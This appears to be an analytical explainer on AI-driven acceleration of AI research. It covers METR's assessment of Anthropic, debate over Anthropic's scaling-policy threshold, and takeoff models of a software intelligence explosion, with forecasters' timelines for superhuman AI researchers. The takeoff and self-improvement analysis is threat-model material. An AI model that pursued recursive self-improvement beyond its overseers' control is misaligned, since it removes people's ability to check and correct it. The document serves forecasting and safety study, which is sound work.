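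METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that the index favours tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so progress on what METR calls "messy" tasks may be slower. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later change look bigger. In the other direction, METR notes that some growth rates have recently risen further and that the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, according to a translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

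Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

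### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but is very uncertain. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that AI's share falls below half once we count the chips that run experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips to match. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

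rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computation available for experiments. Tripling labour alone makes software progress 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both makes it three times as fast. If both grow at the same rate, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion.

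The disagreement is partly about which gains to credit to AI. If Anthropic added chips because its researchers could make good use of them with AI's help, then AI led to the gains from both labour and chips. But a company that gets faster coding and can't get more chips would see only the gain from labour, so Tadepalli's lower figure is a better guide for that company.

Progress in software may also have sped up by more than 1.9 times, because the index reflects training computation too. If growth in training computation supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and has continued at the same pace, the other half must have become 2.8 times as fast to bring the total to 1.9. By Greenblatt's formula, achieving this without extra chips for experiments would take 6.5 times as much research labour. That is more than twice the largest gain in the calculation based on Anthropic's code, so more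 chips or some one-off improvement probably helped.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its own models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed it.

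In the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which describes the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic decided that the new model does not trigger "Autonomy Threat Model 2", its category for risks from automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with several of the card's other risk decisions but objects strongly to this one. He points out that only days earlier METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3, and he accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers.

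Mowshowitz's objection seems largely right. The policy counts expected acceleration as well as acceleration that has already happened, and METR found no major obstacle to further acceleration in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. A company that tells investors it may imminently meet the threshold also has a weak case for treating it as not yet relevant. In Anthropic's favour, METR's confidence interval includes values above and below 2, and its index covers well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall progress. METR also compared recent progress with a 19-month average, which may be lower than the fastest sustained rate.

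METR had a similar complaint about Anthropic's August risk report. After comparing it with a private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast its AI is improving and where the company stands in relation to its policy.

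## What do models of takeoff predict once coding is automated?

People were still running Anthropic's research in October 2026, even though the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae, staff told METR that progress came mainly from researchers using AI as an assistant, not from AI working entirely on its own. Takeoff models estimate what happens when AI takes over the rest of the work.

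All these models contain a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, and that research produces better AI. If an improvement halves the computation that each copy of an AI needs, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips, which doubles its research workforce. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further doubling takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the amount of research needed for each doubling, and otherwise slows down.

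### How r determines whether progress speeds up

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a toy example. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months and progress is slowing. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half and progress is speeding up.

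The general version uses a number called r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which means all the research anyone has done so far. If S is software efficiency and E is cumulative effort, then:

S ∝ E^r

To double S, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, the amount of research per month is proportional to S, so the workforce is twice as large as it was during the previous doubling. Dividing the growth in work by the growth in workforce gives:

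time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, this ratio is 1 and every doubling takes equally long. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and when r is below 1, each takes more. The table shows five doublings, or a 32-fold improvement, assuming the first takes 30 days.

| r | Ratio | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
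|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30 days | 40 | 54 | 73 | 98 | 296 days |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 30 | 27 | 24 | 21 | 19 | 121 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 30 | 19 | 12 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 73 |

Progress can be fast for a while even when r is below 1. With an r of 0.7, software becomes about 30 times better in ten months, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to the recent yearly gain from software and chips combined. With an r of 3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 81 days, which is impossible, so r must eventually fall as software approaches its limits.

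### Is r above 1?

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over any research by comparing how fast software improves with how fast cumulative human research effort grows. Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its median estimate was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for four other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data needed in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle.

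Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1 for AI software, but the evidence only modestly supports this. For language models, which matter most here, they had only a preliminary internal analysis from Epoch AI, which suggested that r was at least as high as for image recognition. The image-recognition figure also measures how efficiently people could train models, while the toy example depends on how efficiently a company can run them. The number of chips available for experiments also grew during those years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the additional chips. In that case, r would be lower if the number of chips were fixed.

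### Davidson's models of the loop

Tom Davidson published a broader takeoff model in 2023. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, describes it. Davidson's model starts from a guess, based on the human brain, at the computation needed to train AI that can do everything people do. It then splits software and chip research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as its "effective compute" (training computation multiplied by software efficiency) grows. This automation speeds up research, which raises effective compute and leads to more automation.

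With its original inputs, Davidson's model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computation and software both grew faster than Davidson assumed, and updating the inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Coding has no special role in this model and is presumably one group of tasks among many, so automating it early would help only until the other tasks became the bottleneck.

Eth and Davidson's model begins later, when AI can do every part of AI research. By then, they argue, the chips that trained such an AI could run millions of copies. The first copies might be so inefficient that each needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But efficiency would improve, and Eth and Davidson guess that software's doubling time would drop from about six months to one or two months.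 After that, r determines whether the pace rises further. Automating coding alone wouldn't start this feedback loop, because people would still do part of the research.

Davidson and Houlden turned the argument into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The number of chips stays constant, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. Each run draws its inputs at random from these ranges:

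| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 to 32 times | 8 |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | About 10 |

The range for r comes from the same measurements, adjusted for the shortage of chips for experiments and for AI becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Under this range, r has about a 60% chance of starting above 1.

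Forethought's best-known estimate is a chance of about 60% that AI makes more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year. Three years is about the time it took to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. Forethought puts the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year at about 20%.

A simple calculation shows where these figures come from. The simulation assumes that software and chips each supplied half of recent progress. Without new chips, making three years of progress in one year therefore requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The initial speed-up is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 32 on a logarithmic scale, so the chance that it exceeds 6 is ln(32/6) / ln(32/2), or 60%. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the other results, assuming the initial pace never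 changes.

| Progress and time | Simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three years in one year | 60% | 60% |
| Ten years in one year | 20% | 17% |
| Three years in four months | 40% | 21% |
| Ten years in four months | 10% | 0% |

The feedback loop barely raises the odds over a full year, presumably because runs that accelerate roughly balance runs that slow down, but it matters much more for short bursts. The 60% therefore depends mainly on the initial speed-up, which is estimated largely from researchers' opinions. Forethought itself has little confidence in the exact numbers.

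### AI 2027 and the automated coder

*AI 2027* made coding a separate step. Its *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* sets the speed at 30 times that engineer's. A superhuman coder can run experiments, but the definition doesn't require it to be good at thinking of them or deciding which to run first. The forecasters still expected the first one to have at least the judgement of a median researcher at a leading company.

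Forethought reports a forecast in which research judgement matters far more than coding. In that forecast, a superhuman coder would make software progress 5 times as fast, while an AI that also surpasses the best human researchers would make it 417 times as fast.

AI Futures Project's December 2025 model keeps this separation, but its coding milestone is an "automated coder", meaning AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model then estimates how long AI takes to become a superhuman AI researcher, which also has research taste equal to the best human's. Research taste is the ability to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. In the last stage, AI does all the research and improves itself until it becomes superintelligent or runs out of ways to progress without more chips.

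Faster coding lets a team set up more experiments, but the team still needs chips to run them. In this model, further improvements in coding therefore matter less and less as chips become the bottleneck. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable and needs no extra chips. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimates that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. The fastest takeoffs usually occur when better taste alone is enough to make each doubling of AI's abilities take less time than the last.

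With Lifland's inputs, the December model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own forecasts were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because AI might also speed up chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. So even Lifland, who takes fast takeoff very seriously, thought superintelligence would probably come more than a year after automated coding.

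### What changed in 2026

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder forward by more than a year. The August revision changed the method. Until then, the forecasters had mostly extended METR's time-horizon trend, but it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now give most weight to coding "uplift", the number of times faster AI makes a company's engineers. In their simplest version, uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate:

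months until an automated coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift from an automated coder and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 for d, which give 21 months.

The wait depends heavily on today's uplift, u, which nobody knows well. If u is 1.2, near the top of METR's latest trial results, the wait is 33 months. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April, and the forecasters' adjusted reading of the staff surveys is that uplift doubles every 3.5 months. With those two values, the wait is 9 months.

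After METR's November report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, if software supplies half of all progress, achieving this speedup on the same chips would take about five times as much research labour.

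The updated forecast uses only the simulated futures in which AI gave a 1.7-fold acceleration in November. In these futures, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. One reason the date is so early is that in most of them, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The arrival date is later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, because growth is slower in those futures.

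Simpler methods also give short takeoffs. In Davidson's toy model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software alone can sustain the acceleration. Cotra gets a similar result by assuming that the acceleration compounds, but she calls this a naive extrapolation.

Keeping only the simulations that match the latest data is reasonable if the model's structure is right and only its inputs were wrong. But an outcome with less than a 4% chance under the model suggests that the structure may be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't determine with confidence what they had missed. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. If part of Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time jump from moving to a larger type of model, the method selects simulations that grow too fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic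 removed had several plausible interpretations.

### What if AI masters coding years before research judgement?

The feedback loop is much weaker if AI can write all the code but people still have to choose the experiments. In the derivation of r, doubling software efficiency doubled every kind of research work. When only coding is automated, better AI increases the amount of code but not the number of good decisions about which experiments to run. Research speeds up once, then stays near its new pace until AI's judgement improves.

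Suppose that when the automated coder arrives, AI would still need six years at the old rate of progress to match the best researchers' judgement. If software and chips each account for half of progress, and chips keep improving at their old rate, the remaining time depends on how much automated coding speeds up software research.

| Effect of automated coding on software progress | Overall progress | Time to cover the six years |
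|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast (the ten-week research project with instant coding) | 1.2 times as fast | 5 years |
| 5 times as fast (*AI 2027*'s forecast) | 3 times as fast | 2 years |

The evidence on how far judgement lags behind coding is mixed. In March, Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from having the judgement of the best researchers. But Brendan Halstead, one of AI Futures Project's forecasters, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched the research taste of "expert humans" on tasks with checkable answers. AI usually does best on such tasks, so the results may be weak evidence about open-ended research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, whereas Lifland and colleagues think it is likely.

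A long gap between automating coding and automating judgement might also delay takeoff less than the table suggests. Greenblatt expects companies to adapt their research to make the most of automated coding. They would also keep adding chips in the meantime, so takeoff could be shorter once AI's judgement caught up.

### Do experiments need too many chips?

Fast coding doesn't supply the chips that experiments run on. Forethought's simulation allows for this, but it assumes that labour can always substitute for chips to some extent, so enough extra labour can produce any speed-up. A more general formula drops that assumption:

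speed-up = [0.55 × L^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.45]^(σ/(σ − 1))

L is the factor by which research labour has grown, the number of chips is constant, and σ measures how easily labour can replace chips. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Greenblatt's. When σ is below 1, the speed-up has a limit, however much labour grows.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 42 | None |
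| 0.8 | 3.0 | 11 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The three speed-ups are within a factor of two of one another at ten times the labour, but they differ almost 20-fold at 900 times. Companies have only recently begun to get large amounts of extra labour from AI, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens at 900 times.

Interviews with AI researchers for *AI 2027* suggest that chips may be less of a bottleneck than Greenblatt's formula implies. The researchers thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the chips, whereas Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for chips gives a slowdown of about 65%. But the interviews covered only a tenfold cut, and Forethought's scenario has a nine-hundredth as many chips as before for each hour of human-equivalent thinking.

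Eth and Davidson reply that the loop itself reduces the computation each experiment needs. If better algorithms halve that computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. AI with good judgement could also choose smaller experiments and stop bad ones early. This reply works best if results from small models reliably predict results for large ones. If useful experiments have to grow along with the best models, much of the gain disappears.

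Sceptics such as Erdil and Barnett doubt that software alone could improve algorithms by more than about a factor of ten, while Forethought expects at least several factors of ten. METR found no major obstacle at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment, according to Infobae.

The shortage of chips is therefore a strong objection to the idea that fast coding alone would drive a takeoff. The objection is weaker if AI also has excellent judgement, because it would learn more from each experiment. It is also weaker if companies keep buying chips, a possibility that Forethought's simulation deliberately excludes.

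### Do training runs take too long?

Many improvements take effect only after a company trains a new model, which may take months. If every generation of AI needs a three-month training run, 20 generations take five years, however quickly agents write the training code.

A company can use better software to shorten training runs, but it can't also use the same gain to make the model more capable. For example, if training becomes four times as efficient, the company could halve the length of the next run and use the remaining factor of two to train a stronger model. Forethought tested a version of its simulation in which companies use some of their software progress to shorten training runs, and its broad conclusions stayed the same.

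Some improvements don't need a new training run. A company can fine-tune an existing model, or give it better instructions or a better harness. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single innovation of this type often improved performance in a particular area as much as training with at least five times the computation. But it seems doubtful that such changes could keep improving AI over many generations without new training runs.

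In August, AI Futures Project began simulating the leading company's training runs, which made takeoff in its model somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also allowed for unknown steps that have to happen in order, giving a 25% chance that getting from automated coding to AI better than top experts at nearly all mental work must take at least six months. Both changes make a takeoff of days or weeks less likely, but do little to rule out one that takes a year.

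### Harder ideas and crowded teams

Measurements of r already account for ideas getting harder to find, so this isn't a separate reason to expect slow progress. But r may fall over time. In one study of algorithms, not just those used in AI, close to half of the algorithm types had almost no efficiency gain over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year. AI software has been improving fast, but it could eventually become more like the first group.

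Forethought models this by reducing r by the same amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limits of software. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the possible doublings, so most of the improvement happens while progress is slowing. If r starts at 3, progress keeps accelerating for two thirds of the doublings.

Adding more workers at the same time also has diminishing returns, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. Forethought includes this "stepping on toes" effect by changing the ratio between successive doublings to:

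2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The smaller p is, the less the doubling time changes from one doubling to the next. With p at 0.5 and r at 3, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last instead of 63%. Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but crowding also lowers r.

AI workers have an advantage here because a company can speed them up instead of adding more of them. Suppose 30 parallel copies do the work of only the square root of 30, or about 5.5 people, because they get in one another's way. If each copy also thinks 30 times as fast as a person, together they do the work of about 164 people. Without the speedup, 900 copies would have the same total working time but do the work of only 30 people. Chips that generate text faster could therefore matter more for takeoff than the ability to run huge numbers of agents.

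### How well do forecasters know the inputs?

Only a few of the inputs to these models have been measured directly, and the best measurements are often of older or different types of AI.

| Input | Evidence | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | Training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023 (95% interval 5 to 14) | Measured, but leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning |
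| r | Growth in efficiency and in numbers of researchers | Measured for image recognition and some other fields, preliminary for language models |
| Initial speed-up from automating research | Five researchers guessed 2 to 20 times for overall progress | Opinion |
| How easily labour replaces chips | Interviews and assumptions | Very uncertain |
| AI's research taste | P-Zero Research's tests on checkable tasks | Early and narrow |
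| Distance to the limits of software | Comparison with how efficiently people learn | Mostly guesswork |

Eth and Davidson use a doubling time of six months for software efficiency, while Forethought uses three. The researchers who guessed the initial speed-up gave inconsistent answers, averaging 5 times when they estimated the total directly and 14 times when they estimated the separate causes. Forethought converts these to speed-ups of 10 and 28 times for software progress alone.

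How far training efficiency can improve before reaching its limits is hardest to estimate. Forethought estimates that training the first AI able to do all AI research could become about 10,000 times more efficient before the AI learned as efficiently as people do. Any further gains depend on how much more efficient than human learning AI training can be.

More detailed models don't solve this problem, because they need more inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in AI Futures Project's December model and uses only eight itself. It notes that changing just one of the 33, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That sensitivity was one reason the forecasters switched to coding uplift in August. Uplift has a clearer endpoint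 than the time horizon but is harder to measure.

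## How far should fast software production move forecasts of transformative AI?

Learning that agents ported Bun in 11 days could give a forecaster two reasons to expect transformative AI sooner. First, the port is evidence that AI is more capable than the forecaster thought, so less progress remains to be made. Second, the same ability may also speed up progress, because AI companies can use it in their own research. The first reason would apply even if no company ever used coding agents for research, and the second even if the port surprised nobody.

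### Counting each effect once

Forecasters can easily count the speed-up twice, as Greenblatt of Redwood Research warns in a footnote to his April 2026 forecast. He had always assumed that progress would get faster as AI came closer to automating research. When he learned that AI was further along than he had thought, his forecast already included faster progress, so he had no reason to adjust for it again.

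The C compiler, the Bun port and the Copilot port are overlapping evidence, because all three depended on AI getting good at writing software that it can check itself. Someone who has already changed their forecast because of the compiler should change it less for the Bun port than someone who hasn't.

A large program can also seem to be stronger evidence of AI capability than it is. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra argues that most software projects that take a person a year are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make steady progress on a project of any size, so a program ten times as large needn't mean a much more capable AI. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

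It is also unclear how well an AI's programming skill indicates its other skills. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that AI companies train their models heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. If this training also improves judgement on open-ended work, fast coding is a sign of general progress. If it doesn't, AI could become a superhuman programmer and still be mediocre at running a research programme. Wiblin says outsiders know very little about how much the training improves other skills.

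### Why Greenblatt nearly doubled his estimate

Greenblatt raised his probability of full AI research automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, perhaps 26%. He gives 30% for a slightly easier milestone, parity in AI research. At parity, the leading AI company would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by firing all its human researchers.

Raising the probability from 15% to 26% doubles the odds, from 0.18 to 0.35. By Bayes' rule, that is correct if what he had seen was twice as likely in a world where automation comes by 2028 as in one where it comes later.

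Three of his four reasons treat fast coding as evidence:

- AI could already do programming tasks that he had expected to come later. He had thought its time horizon on easily checked tasks would be about 4 times its horizon on METR's tasks, and it looked more like 20 times.
- On easily checked tasks, the horizon seemed to be growing faster than exponentially. An agent that keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes can carry on with a task of almost any length, so each doubling gets easier.
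- Fairly simple changes to the harness and instructions made a big difference, so people were probably getting less out of existing models than they could.

His fourth reason was that such agents might speed up AI research. He was unsure by how much, since little of that research is easy to check and the agents' judgement was poor. He also expected growth in computing power to slow within about three years, as chip production or investment reached its limits. His numbers weren't very stable, and he had moved back towards later dates in the week before publishing them.

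Greenblatt's median forecast for parity in AI research was early 2031, and he gives Cotra's as early 2030. A later milestone is parity in everything needed to maintain and improve AI, including mining, construction and making chips and robots. His median for that, which also covered fighting wars, was late 2034, and Cotra's was mid-2032.

The gap between the median dates for two successive milestones overstates how long the second step will probably take. Suppose two steps each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year. But the chance that both take one year is only 36%, so the median for the two together is 11 years, ten years longer than the median for the first step alone. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity comes before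 2035, he expects the second to follow in about 1.75 years.

### Did AI do what he predicted for 2026?

Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on easily checked programming tasks that take people years to decades, provided the tasks needed few new ideas. He expected AI to reach 90% success only on far shorter tasks, probably ones that take people hours or days.

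AI has completed some tasks of the length he had in mind, including the Bun and Copilot ports and the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But people supervised all three projects, and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

The benchmark results look less favorable to the prediction. No AI in the first SWE-Marathon results succeeded on more than 30% of its attempts. However, that benchmark allows at most ten hours, while Greenblatt assumed a budget as large as a person's pay for the same work. No benchmark has tested AI on many year-long tasks with budgets that large. The prediction therefore looks plausible, but its claim that AI would succeed half the time remains unconfirmed.

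He was less accurate about work inside AI companies, where he thought the time horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* discusses OpenAI figures that imply a horizon of a little over two hours in October, while METR had already measured about 12 hours on its own tasks in February. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's figures cover only research tasks, but the gap looks larger than he thought.

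Even so, Greenblatt underestimated how much AI research would accelerate. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In August, AI Futures Project cited his private estimate that AI was multiplying research labour by 1.7. His formula converts that to software progress about 1.3 times as fast. Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. So AI's performance on typical research tasks can look disappointing while Anthropic's overall progress is faster than expected.

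Cotra had a similar experience with time horizons. In January, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she guessed that the longest horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's tasks are too short to show whether she was right.

### Forecasts after METR's November report

AI Futures Project's forecasts changed the most. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe superhuman AI arriving in 2027, the year they considered most likely. Their median forecasts were somewhat later because they thought it could also take much longer. In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update made little difference. At that point, the forecasters judged that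 AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*.

After METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. He and his colleagues now all expect one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

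Most of this change seems to come from evidence about how capable AI already is and how fast it is improving. One of their simplest methods assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, and gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, which includes the feedback loop, gives February 2027. That is only five to seven months earlier than the first method, and part of the difference comes from assuming that AI's research taste was already better in September.

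Some forecasters moved much less. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecast in November because he had already taken the AI companies' statements seriously. He would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows progress down.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updates strongly towards AI research automation coming soon but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. Anthropic's acceleration could mean that better AI supplies more research labour than expected, or that each unit of research produces more progress. Davidson argues that anyone who accepts the acceleration has to raise their estimate of at least one. Raising both by the full amount would also count the same evidence twice.

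| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa of METR | February | Over 99% of AI research automated | Median late 2032 |
| Greenblatt | April | Parity in AI research | 30% by end of 2028, median early 2031 |
| Cotra (quoted by Greenblatt) | April | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 |
| Wiblin | July | AI research fully automated | Plausible in 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
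| Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat below 50% for 2027 |

Kwa deliberately chose conservative assumptions for the METR model, but most of its simulations still give 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Since January, Wiblin had moved his own forecast about a year earlier, but he still saw a real chance that takeoff would last until the mid-2030s.

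These forecasts are not independent. Kokotajlo partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt in choosing his inputs, and Cotra thanks all three for their help with her November post. Nearly everyone who changed their forecasts in November was reacting to the same METR report, much of which Anthropic had redacted. The shift by five forecasters is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same view separately.

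Some statements have been far more alarming than the table. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls fears of such an early catastrophe an outlier and reports that most people in the AI safety community still expect the most extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

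### How a speed-up changes the date

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster thinks AI research automation is five years of progress away, measured at the pace before October 2025, but then lowers the estimate to four years of progress because of the Bun port and similar projects. The table shows the date of automation at several speeds of progress, assuming each speed stays constant.

| Speed of AI progress | Five years remaining | Four years remaining |
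|---|---|---|
| Old pace | December 2031 | December 2030 |
| 1.2 times as fast | February 2031 | April 2030 |
| 1.9 times as fast | July 2029 | January 2029 |
| 3 times as fast | August 2028 | April 2028 |

The speed of 1.2 comes from the ten-week research project with instant coding, assuming software supplies half of all progress. The speed of 1.9 is METR's estimate for Anthropic, and 3 is the highest speed that METR would not find surprising. Instant coding alone brings the date forward by ten months, compared with 28 months at a speed of 1.9 and 40 months at a speed of 3.

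Together, the evidence and the speed-up move the date from December 2031 to January 2029. That is 35 months earlier, compared with 40 if their separate effects are added. The combined effect is smaller because needing one year less of progress saves 12 months at the old pace but only about six at 1.9 times that pace.

The correct shift also depends on how much speed-up the original forecast assumed. If the forecaster already expected progress to be 1.5 times as fast, the five years of progress would take 40 months and end in April 2030. Replacing 1.5 with 1.9 moves the date to July 2029. Dividing the 40 months by 1.9 would give September 2028, which is ten months too early because it counts the first speed-up twice.

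A constant speed of 1.9 could be too high if part of the acceleration was temporary. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that new data, extra hiring or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. A speed of 1.9 could also be too low, since The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing signs that AI working on its own will soon contribute more. The table applies only to companies progressing this fast, and METR studied only Anthropic.

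### What lies between software and transformation?

Automating AI research would not immediately change how people build houses, treat patients or grow food. If programming accounted for 2% of the cost of everything an economy produces, making it free would save 2%. Any larger gain would have to come from people using the cheap software to change other work.

Growth in the supply of chips depends partly on slow physical investment. Wiblin reports that the world's computing power is tripling each year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20%. Better chip designs and more efficient use of existing factories can make up some of the difference. Rents for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% in the first half of 2026, which suggests that demand was growing faster than supply.

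Laboratories have a similar problem, because AI can suggest experiments faster than people can do them. If AI saves a scientist eight hours of a 40-hour week, and the scientist spends them all on more research, output rises by a quarter. It rises by less if the laboratory's equipment is already in constant use. Cells also still take as long to grow, and a trial that measures two-year survival takes at least two years.

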